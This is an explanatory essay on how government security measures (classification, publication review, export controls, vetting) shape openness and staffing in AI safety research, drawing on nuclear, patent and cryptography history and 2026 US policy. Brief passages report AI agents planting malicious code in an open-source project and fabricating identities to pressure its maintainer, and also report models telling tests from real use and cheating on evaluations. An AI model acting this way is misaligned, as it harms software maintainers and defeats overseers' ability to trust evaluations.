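# How state security attention affects openness and talent in AI safety research

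## AI safety research and the means by which a state can control a field

AI safety research is work to find, measure and reduce the ways artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm. For most of its short history it was a small academic and philanthropic concern, and security agencies had little reason to notice it. They now have a reason because the most capable general models (frontier models) can help people break into computer networks and may help them build weapons. Security scholars call the resulting change of status "securitisation". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as recasting an issue as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers.

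A government that sees a science as a security matter has a fairly standard set of tools. It can classify results, review papers before publication, decide which foreigners may see the work, check the backgrounds of staff, investigate scientists, and stop people at the border. Physicists, cryptographers and virologists have all faced some of these tools. They affect what researchers publish, who can work with whom across borders, and where researchers choose to work.

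### What the field produces and who works in it

Of the work that AI safety researchers produce, governments are most interested in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a weapon. Testers give the model a task that resembles part of a real attack, try to get its best performance (which can mean getting round its refusals), and compare the result with what a skilled person could do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

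Alignment research looks for training methods that make a model do what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. Work on safeguards develops trained refusals, monitors and training-data filters to prevent people from misusing capable models. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an assessment of one such filter, used on protein models that anyone can download, and found that it was effective and selective but might not survive further training. Incident reports record unplanned behaviour by AI systems. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, described an example from August in which AI agents, during routine tests, tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and made up online identities to press its maintainer into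 accepting it.

Outsiders have to be able to check AI safety research because its tests are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use. A score alone is therefore weak evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out what a company could show an outside evaluator, from assertions about its internal tests to full reports and transcripts. Transcripts help an evaluator catch a wrong method or a misleading result, but they may also contain hazardous information. This conflict is the basic difficulty with openness in the field, and it would exist even if no government took an interest.

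Few people work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which draws on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time posts, 600 of them technical and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The method involved much guesswork, and readers objected that the total was too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 counted. Even if the true number is double, losing a few dozen specialists would hurt the field.

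AI safety researchers work in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, in government bodies such as UK AISI, in university groups from MIT to Peking University, and in nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its safety papers from a similarly mixed list of 35 labs. But the companies hold the frontier models, and everyone else needs their permission to study those models closely. A rule that binds only a company can therefore also stop research at a university.

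### Why security services take an interest

Part of the reason is what the tests cover. UK AISI has got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks, according to an article that ran in both News Times and The Star. A full record of the testers' methods would be useful to anyone who wanted to use AI systems to cause such harm.

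Testers also handle models that the public has not seen. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that the version inside a company is typically more capable and less constrained than the one on sale. A spy who recruits a tester therefore learns what model a rival is about to have and where its weak points are. A spy might also obtain the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model for good. Stolen weights would pose the same problems that the *International AI Safety Report* describes for weights that developers release on purpose: nobody can recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and they can run outside any monitoring.

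In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement named no cases, and the NSA had a motive to stress the threat because it was then denying reports that it was slowing the labs down. The threat is still plausible, given what the labs hold.

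The White House had already issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June, addressed to the heads of the CIA and the FBI among others. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, says these partnerships may offer threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, shared research, and better physical and cyber security. The memorandum also calls for the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies so that security staff get the newest models sooner, GovExec (2026) reported. An executive order from the same month gives the government a more direct role in testing. Under it, the NSA's director decides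 which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber skills, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains.

Closeness to the security services does not determine how open an AI tester will be. UK AISI recruits some of its roughly 100 staff from British intelligence agencies and works with the country's national security bodies but still publishes its research, while its American counterpart, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), has stopped publishing, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November.

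### The instruments

**Classification** is a legal marking that restricts information to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. It usually covers what a government produces, owns or pays for. The major American exception is Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes the Act as a precedent for sensitive AI research, including research that no government commissioned.

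**A secrecy order** forbids an inventor from disclosing a patent application. In the US, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 authorizes these orders, which can apply to people who have never received public money. But they apply only to people who seek a patent, and a safety researcher with a new evaluation will more often write a paper instead.

**Prepublication review** is a requirement or agreement to show a text to the government before publishing it. The duty can come from a statute, an employment contract, a grant or an informal agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests it for AI organisations that pose a high risk, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed up the review. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, the NSA was considering in December 2026 whether to review AI findings in cryptography before publication.

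**Export controls** require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. US law also covers "deemed exports", in which controlled technology is released to a foreign person inside the country. The release counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The fundamental research exclusion exempts openly published basic and applied research. A weapons or cyber evaluation of an unreleased model may fall under the rules because, as Just Security notes, the model's answers could release controlled information to whoever runs the test.

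A **security clearance** is a government's decision, made after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. **Vetting** is a broader term for any check of a person's background and foreign ties before they get access to something. A company can vet its staff without any of them holding a clearance.

**Investigation and surveillance** involve police or counter-intelligence officers examining a scientist's contacts, funding, travel or messages. The case may end in a charge, a quiet dismissal or no action. The South China Morning Post reported that some Chinese-American professors lost their posts during the first Trump administration for allegedly failing to disclose ties to institutions in China.

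A state uses **visa controls** to decide which foreigners may enter and stay. The same newspaper quoted Chinese scholars who had lost ten-year US visas without explanation. A state that fears losing its experts, or what they know, can also use **exit controls**, such as holding their passports or requiring them to ask permission to travel.

| Instrument | Who imposes it | What it catches | Outcome it touches first |
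|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government agencies, or a statute | Results and data | Publication |
| Secrecy order | Patent office, on a security agency's advice | Patent applications | Publication |
| Prepublication review | Security agency, public funder or employer | Manuscripts and talks | Publication |
| Export controls | Export licensing authorities | Technology and information that reach foreigners | Work across borders |
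| Clearances and vetting | Government for clearances; employers too for vetting | Staff and applicants | Choice of workplace |
| Investigation and surveillance | Police and counter-intelligence services | Scientists under suspicion, often over foreign ties | Work across borders |
| Visa and exit controls | Immigration and border authorities | People who move or travel | Choice of workplace |

The last column lists only the first effect. Classification, for example, first restricts a document but soon affects careers, because a scientist who cannot publish has little to show the next employer.

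### How an instrument changes research

The simplest way for a state to control a field is through rules that exclude people from projects. This happened on a large scale in June 2026, when a US government letter about two Anthropic models led the company to cut off access for its own foreign employees. On a smaller scale, a hypothetical Brazilian interpretability researcher in San Francisco might spend a year tracing how a model represents deception, then lose access when her company restricts the next model by nationality. Her project would pass to a colleague who does not know her methods.

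The Federation of American Scientists argues that when US grant reviews reject scientists over their affiliations, those scientists keep their ideas and gain a reason to seek funding elsewhere, possibly from a rival state. This argument does not establish how often scientists act on that incentive. But it means that the number of people excluded is not a reliable measure of how much security a government has gained.

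Delay can do nearly as much damage as a ban where the object of study changes quickly. Just Security describes the licensing of foreign staff: each application covers one person, and until the answer comes the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work. Reviews of papers cost time in the same way. Suppose, to invent a case, that a university group finds a reliable way round a model's safeguards in March and sends its paper to a government reviewer. Permission arrives in October, with no changes. By then the company has replaced the model, and users spent seven months with a flaw that other researchers could have helped to fix. (A reviewer might answer that attackers spent the same seven months without the recipe. Both can be true.)

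Self-censorship does not require a decision by any official. People sometimes give up lawful work because they fear investigation or punishment, which is usually called a chilling effect. In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student in Toronto plans a chapter on cyber evaluations with a co-author in Shanghai. After reading about an investigation at another university, she asks her supervisor whether the chapter is legal. The supervisor says it probably is, but she writes about something else because she can't be certain. Vague rules deter more lawful work than strict rules of the same scope, because cautious people who can't tell exactly what is banned also avoid work that might be.

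The slowest channel is selection, the effect on who enters the field. In another invented example, an institute advertises ten posts that require a clearance and five years' residence. A gifted engineer from Bangalore reads the notice and doesn't apply, and neither does a local graduate who dislikes the idea of a government file on her private life. After several rounds of hiring, the staff come mainly from defence and intelligence, and they naturally ask the questions they know from that work. Selection has a benefit, since people with clearances can use secret knowledge of weapons to design better tests, but it may also tilt the field's agenda. RUSI already sees independent evaluators leaning towards national-security circles as they develop their methods, though it does not measure the trend.

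One rule can affect a field in several ways at once. A clearance requirement excludes applicants who fail and delays those waiting for a decision. It also deters some people from applying, and unlike the first two groups, they don't appear in any records.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Databases do not record papers that nobody wrote or jobs that nobody took. In *The Securitization of Science*, a draft study of China's scientific output, Wagner (2026) acknowledges that publication records omit classified research and partnerships that fear prevented before they produced a paper. Wagner concludes that the visible record gives a lower bound on the effect of policy. That conclusion is too strong, because visible changes also have other causes.

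In the study's figures, China's international papers increased between 2018 and 2025, but its domestic papers grew faster. China's total output in Scopus, a large index of scientific publications, rose from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million, while papers with only domestic authors rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. Subtracting the domestic papers from the totals leaves roughly 140,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025. Their share of output fell from about 23 percent to 18 percent because of the faster domestic growth, so the decline doesn't show that scientists retreated under pressure.

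A comparison group is the usual remedy. The researcher takes the change among people whom a policy affects and subtracts the change, over the same period, among similar people whom it does not affect:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

The subtraction removes whatever moved both groups, such as a pandemic or a fashion in research. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have moved alike, which no data can fully prove. In Wagner's comparison of fields, computer science, engineering and physics lost only 3 to 6 percentage points of their international share, while psychology, nursing and dentistry lost 8 to 24. If security policy were driving collaborators apart, the fields closest to military use should have lost the most. Wagner takes the pattern as a sign that researchers kept their most valuable partnerships and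 let the marginal ones go. But domestic research in the health fields could equally have grown unusually fast, which would make them a poor comparison group, and their decline could then mask a chill in computer science. Wagner acknowledges that the study cannot separate these causes.

Changes in word choice may be another sign of state pressure. Wagner compared titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2014–2017 with those from 2019–2023, using about 9,000 papers with a Chinese affiliation and a worldwide sample of about 14,400. The word "jamming" became 51 percent less frequent in the Chinese-affiliated papers and 382 percent more frequent worldwide. "Cryptography" fell by 63 percent in the Chinese-affiliated papers and 6 percent worldwide, while "agriculture" rose more than fifteenfold in the Chinese-affiliated papers and fourfold worldwide. These changes look like authors choosing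 safer language. But the average security-related term rose more in the Chinese-affiliated papers (122 percent) than worldwide (86 percent), and by far the largest increases were in "drone" and "UAV", which a cautious author would be unlikely to choose. The worldwide sample also includes Chinese papers, which makes the difference between the two groups less clear. Wagner calls the results preliminary and leaves open whether the research itself changed or only its description.

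In AI safety, the effects of state security rules are hard to separate from those of commercial pressure. Companies do much of the work, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that they have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. If a lab publishes fewer evaluations after a new security rule, it may be responding to the rule or to competition. To help distinguish the two, a researcher could track publications within the same companies after a rule that covers cyber and weapons tests but not interpretability. The rule would be the more likely cause if papers on the tests declined while interpretability papers continued, whereas a decline in both would point to commercial pressure. To study the effect on careers, a researcher could compare job applications before and after a vetting requirement, broken down by nationality, with applications for similar posts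 that don't require vetting. Employers hold those records, so the researcher would need their cooperation.

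## Classified results: from nuclear physics to government tests of AI models

Classification has its longest record in nuclear physics, where the scientists started it themselves, before any government asked them to.

### Szilard's campaign and the Breit committee

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence that neutrons can split uranium in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and had assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He saw that if each splitting nucleus released two or more neutrons, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to measure how many neutrons were released, and raised the possibility of keeping such results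 out of the journals.

Szilard found the extra neutrons in his own experiment at Columbia University in early March. Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had found them too, and they published in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's circle then proposed a pact on future results, under which physicists would send papers to journals to establish priority and editors would hold them back. British colleagues were willing. Joliot declined by cable in early April, calling the proposal reasonable but too late, since an American news service had already reported related work. He also had a research lead to protect. His refusal ended the pact, which needed every capable laboratory to take part. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). By the end of the month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted German ministries,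 and officials in Berlin had held a first meeting on uranium.

Szilard tried again after the war began. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, a long paper on a uranium-graphite reactor and asked the editor not to print it yet. That spring Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, also at Columbia, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and the group did not publish it.

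Private persuasion did not stop every sensitive paper. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the element just before plutonium in the periodic table, and British physicists protested that an American journal had printed it. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a screening committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him manuscripts that touched on fission, and he passed them to members who knew the subject. If they thought a paper could help a bomb project, they asked the author to delay publication. The journal recorded the date each paper arrived so that the author kept the credit, and many of these papers appeared after the war. The committee could not compel anyone, but it worked largely because its members were physicists who could tell a risky result from a harmless one,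 and because authors shared their fear of a German bomb.

### Compartments and Restricted Data

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided it into compartments so that each worker would know only what the job required. He had good reason to do this, since a spy in one compartment could betray only one part of the work. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer had the rule relaxed so that scientists could discuss the whole problem, and Klaus Fuchs, who was passing information to Moscow, attended the discussions.

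The compartments also created a safety hazard, which Richard Feynman described in a lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The Army knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed and assumed that smaller quantities were safe. Nobody had told the plant that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount in solution could go critical. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and insisted that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers there learned the physics. He told the story some thirty years later and liked to entertain, so he may have embellished the details, but it still shows how classification kept a necessary fact from the people responsible for safety.

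Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the "born secret" category of Restricted Data, which covered information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power. It barred sharing this information even with the British, who had helped build the bomb. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act to let private companies build reactors and the government share more with allies, but it kept the category. The government interprets the law to mean that a physicist who works out a weapon design at home, without clearance or government funding, has produced Restricted Data and may not tell anyone about it.

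### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The withheld graphite figure is the usual example of secrecy that worked. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite works if it contains almost no boron, which readily absorbs neutrons, and Szilard had learned from manufacturers that commercial graphite contained some. In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite's neutron absorption in Heidelberg and got a figure that looked too high for a reactor. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, which saboteurs and bombers later put out of action. The story goes that if Fermi had published his figure, the Germans would have noticed that Bothe's was wrong.

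Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) gives reasons to doubt this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem with graphite to impurities and informed the army's weapons office, which judged that graphite of the necessary purity would cost too much, while Norwegian heavy water seemed available. In early 1942 the German army also decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, for reasons that had little to do with moderators. The missing figure may have delayed the Germans, but it's hard to argue that it kept them from building a weapon.

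Withholding research also revealed information. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, was serving in the air force in early 1942 when he searched American physics journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Americans in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. As David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research the previous autumn, so Flerov confirmed what the state had reason to suspect. Still, he reached the right conclusion using only a library. He would have had less evidence if the screeners had let harmless fission papers through.

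The law of Restricted Data had its main court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist whose only scientific training was a few college courses, had pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified reading, factory visits and interviews. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. The government argued that the article was Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found the material. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly curtailing a right. While the appeal was pending, other people worked out similar descriptions, and in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed one. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

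No appeals court ever decided whether "born secret" is compatible with the First Amendment. Extending the Atomic Energy Act's approach to AI research would therefore mean relying on a rule that the government has enforced against a publisher for only about six months. The case also shows that an injunction can do little once several people can reach the same result from public material.

### Secret patents

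*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), a study of American patents by the Duke University economist Daniel Gross, gives better evidence of secrecy's average effect on a field than a handful of episodes can. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued about 11,000 secrecy orders. An order barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, stopped the examination of the application and ruled out filing for a patent abroad. The office rescinded nearly all the orders when the war ended, so researchers can see what had been hidden.

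Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the orders in technical classes that were heavily affected and in classes that were mostly spared. He also looked at whether later inventors built on the hidden inventions as much as on comparable public ones. The orders appear to have kept the sensitive technology out of public view. But firms moved their inventive work away from the affected classes, an effect that lasted until at least 1960, and the orders impeded both commercial use and follow-on invention. Officials picked radar, electronics and synthetic materials because these mattered to the war, and demand in such fields might have changed after 1945 anyway. The comparison only partly corrects for this.

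The orders lasted a few years, but the shift away from the affected classes lasted about fifteen, which suggests that people who change direction under secrecy do not simply come back when it ends. Congress made the system permanent in peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Agencies now review each order yearly, and about 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. Academics have occasionally received them, including George Davida, a university cryptographer, in 1978. For AI safety, Gross's study matters mainly as evidence of how inventors respond when a government closes part of a field.

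### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made classification part of how the United States tests frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark of cyber skills, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", organisations given early access to strengthen their defences. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

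On paper, the order classifies only the government's own benchmarking of cyber skills. It does not cover alignment or interpretability, and it places no duty on a university group that tests a public model and publishes the results. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order does not define. Earlier testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with NIST did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST is the standards institute in the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

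The government then withheld more than the order had classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that everyone else, including researchers and US allies, had to guess.

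Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios, for its report *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the company's own staff. If so, an alignment team could lose access in the last month before release, when it finally has a nearly finished model to study. The framework may make an exception for safety work, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

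Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing but argues that the executive branch is choosing which products reach the market without a published rule or a stated legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first documents released ran to 132 pages and were almost entirely blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In the autumn the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

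The fullest account of that refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from an obscure website called Bot Mutiny. It summarises a letter and index that the plaintiff posted. The government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld on several grounds, including the exemption for national security. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. A benchmark's questions would lose their value if they leaked, but it's harder to see why every line of a seven-page set of procedures would. When the site published in November, it had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

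### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The account rests on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the testing continued, citing two people familiar with the centre.

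Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and the effort to protect infrastructure, and asked only that the administration let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible", publish. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had warned American developers away from unsafe Chinese products. Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with researchers. The wording is ambiguous, and the director may decide only which models are covered, but Budd's reading shows how little the order settles about disclosure.

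Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's model reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study these and publish "as appropriate".

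The halt was less complete than these letters suggest, or than ABC News implied when it later reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications showed three evaluations from after the June instruction, all of Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, which CAISI tested jointly with UK AISI. The centre also published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. In November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a call for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence" or "SI", improves what people can do. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale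 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

American models appear in these evaluations only for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese model's general abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its cyber skills as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both already months old. The same summary doesn't mention propaganda or censorship, which supports Khanna's complaint. The Kimi K3 report refers to the strongest American systems only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

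The June instruction does not explain all of this. The last entry on NIST's list about testing an American model before release is from December 2024, when CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart examined OpenAI's o1. In the year and a half before the halt, the model evaluations that the centre chose to publish were already about Chinese systems. That could be because of rivalry with China, or because companies expect confidentiality in return for voluntary access. The instruction may still have stopped a report on Mythos or another American model of 2026, but there is no public evidence that CAISI had such a report ready.

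### The case for classified testing

Some tests of AI models cannot be done in the open, and tests involving nuclear weapons design are the clearest example. To judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is right, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which is Restricted Data. An AI company's uncleared staff can tell that a model sounds confident, but they can't lawfully find out whether its answer is correct.

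Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Starting in April 2024, NNSA specialists tested Claude models in a classified setting. They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that people without clearances could use it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. Anthropic tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts and announced in August 2025 that it had caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

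The safeguard thus drew on secret knowledge while most of its design was made public, which is about the best that classified testing can offer. Because Anthropic published its figures, outsiders can also see their limits. When a test of n cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n (at 95 percent confidence). If 100 of the prompts were harmless, up to 3 percent of harmless nuclear conversations might trigger the safeguard in real use, and Anthropic did report some false alarms after deployment, from conversations about nuclear news. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a deeper doubt in *Wired* in 2025. She argued that if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would tell us little about whether the NNSA's probing had been thorough. Only someone with access to both the probes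 and the training data could settle that.

The case for classifying cyber test results is weaker, but real. Transcripts of the tests can be hazardous. An intelligence agency may also test a model against flaws the agency has not disclosed, and a rival could learn from the results which attacks the United States expects. A Semafor columnist who thinks secret methods do nothing for public confidence still grants that a government would want to keep early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private.

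Apart from guarding against spies, secrecy also helps keep tests and thresholds effective. Test questions that appear online tend to end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers scores higher than its abilities warrant. Developers who know the exact threshold for a covered model could keep a model just below it. Schools keep exam papers secret for the same reason, but they publish the syllabus and the pass rates.

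Nuclear secrets are also easier to keep than secrets about AI models. Fermi's graphite figure was hard to reproduce without tons of pure graphite and a good laboratory. Anyone with an account can test an AI model once it is on sale, so a classified finding about it may stay secret only until then. After that, classification mainly protects the government's methods and what it learned from versions without safeguards, which the public never uses.

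### What outside researchers lose

A published evaluation lets readers judge how far to trust its results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The best closed model in earlier tests completed it seven times in ten. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent for Kimi K3 and from about 35 to 93 percent for the closed model. A reader can therefore trust the order of the two models much more than either percentage.

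The report also discloses test conditions that affect what the scores mean. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its builders had put in a path for the attacker to find. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks because of how the model was hosted. Any of these facts might lead another researcher to rerun the test or distrust a headline about it. The designation "covered frontier model", delivered without a method or a score, gives researchers no basis for doing either.

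Errors in such tests are common enough to matter. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, a task may be broken, or a model may cheat. Cheating is a serious enough problem that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page features a post about it. Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise able to catch mistakes.

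Secrecy affects safety teams at the companies less, because a government tester can tell a developer privately what it found. The public sees such findings only if the developer or the tester publishes them. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may be due to secrecy or to resources, since UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In either case, researchers in the US who want to know what a government found wrong with an American model currently have to read the British results.

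The effect on the testers is harder to see. ABC News reported departures from the centre, and an evaluator who can't publish has an obvious reason to leave. But the White House also removed one director within days in April, and his successor resigned in July. The office is too small for anyone to separate the effect of the publication halt from that of the leadership changes.

The UK AI Security Institute has found a workable division between what to publish and what to withhold. It describes the kinds of task it uses, their levels of difficulty and the models' results without releasing the tasks themselves, as it did in July for two open-weight Chinese models. CAISI could do the same for American models, since its current mission is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

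The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, provide a second review of the tests that have to stay classified. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Their reviews would take time and money, and the agencies would keep the final decision. Cleared reviewers could catch a broken task or a badly chosen threshold. But the centres depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, and their reviewers could not share what they learned with the university groups and foreign institutes that are trying to build better tests.

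## Government review of papers: cryptography from 1977 to December 2026

Nuclear physicists asked for secrecy before their governments did, but in cryptography the request came from the government and went to people who made their careers by publishing. Until the 1970s nearly all serious American work on making and breaking codes took place inside the NSA. Then, in November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. The NSA could now expect foreign governments to read about good codes in American journals and start using them.

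### Meyer's letter and the Davida order

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which runs many of the field's journals and conferences, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. He pointed out that US arms-export rules covered cryptographic equipment and related technical data. Foreigners attended IEEE conferences, so a speaker who presented new work might be exporting arms without a licence. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

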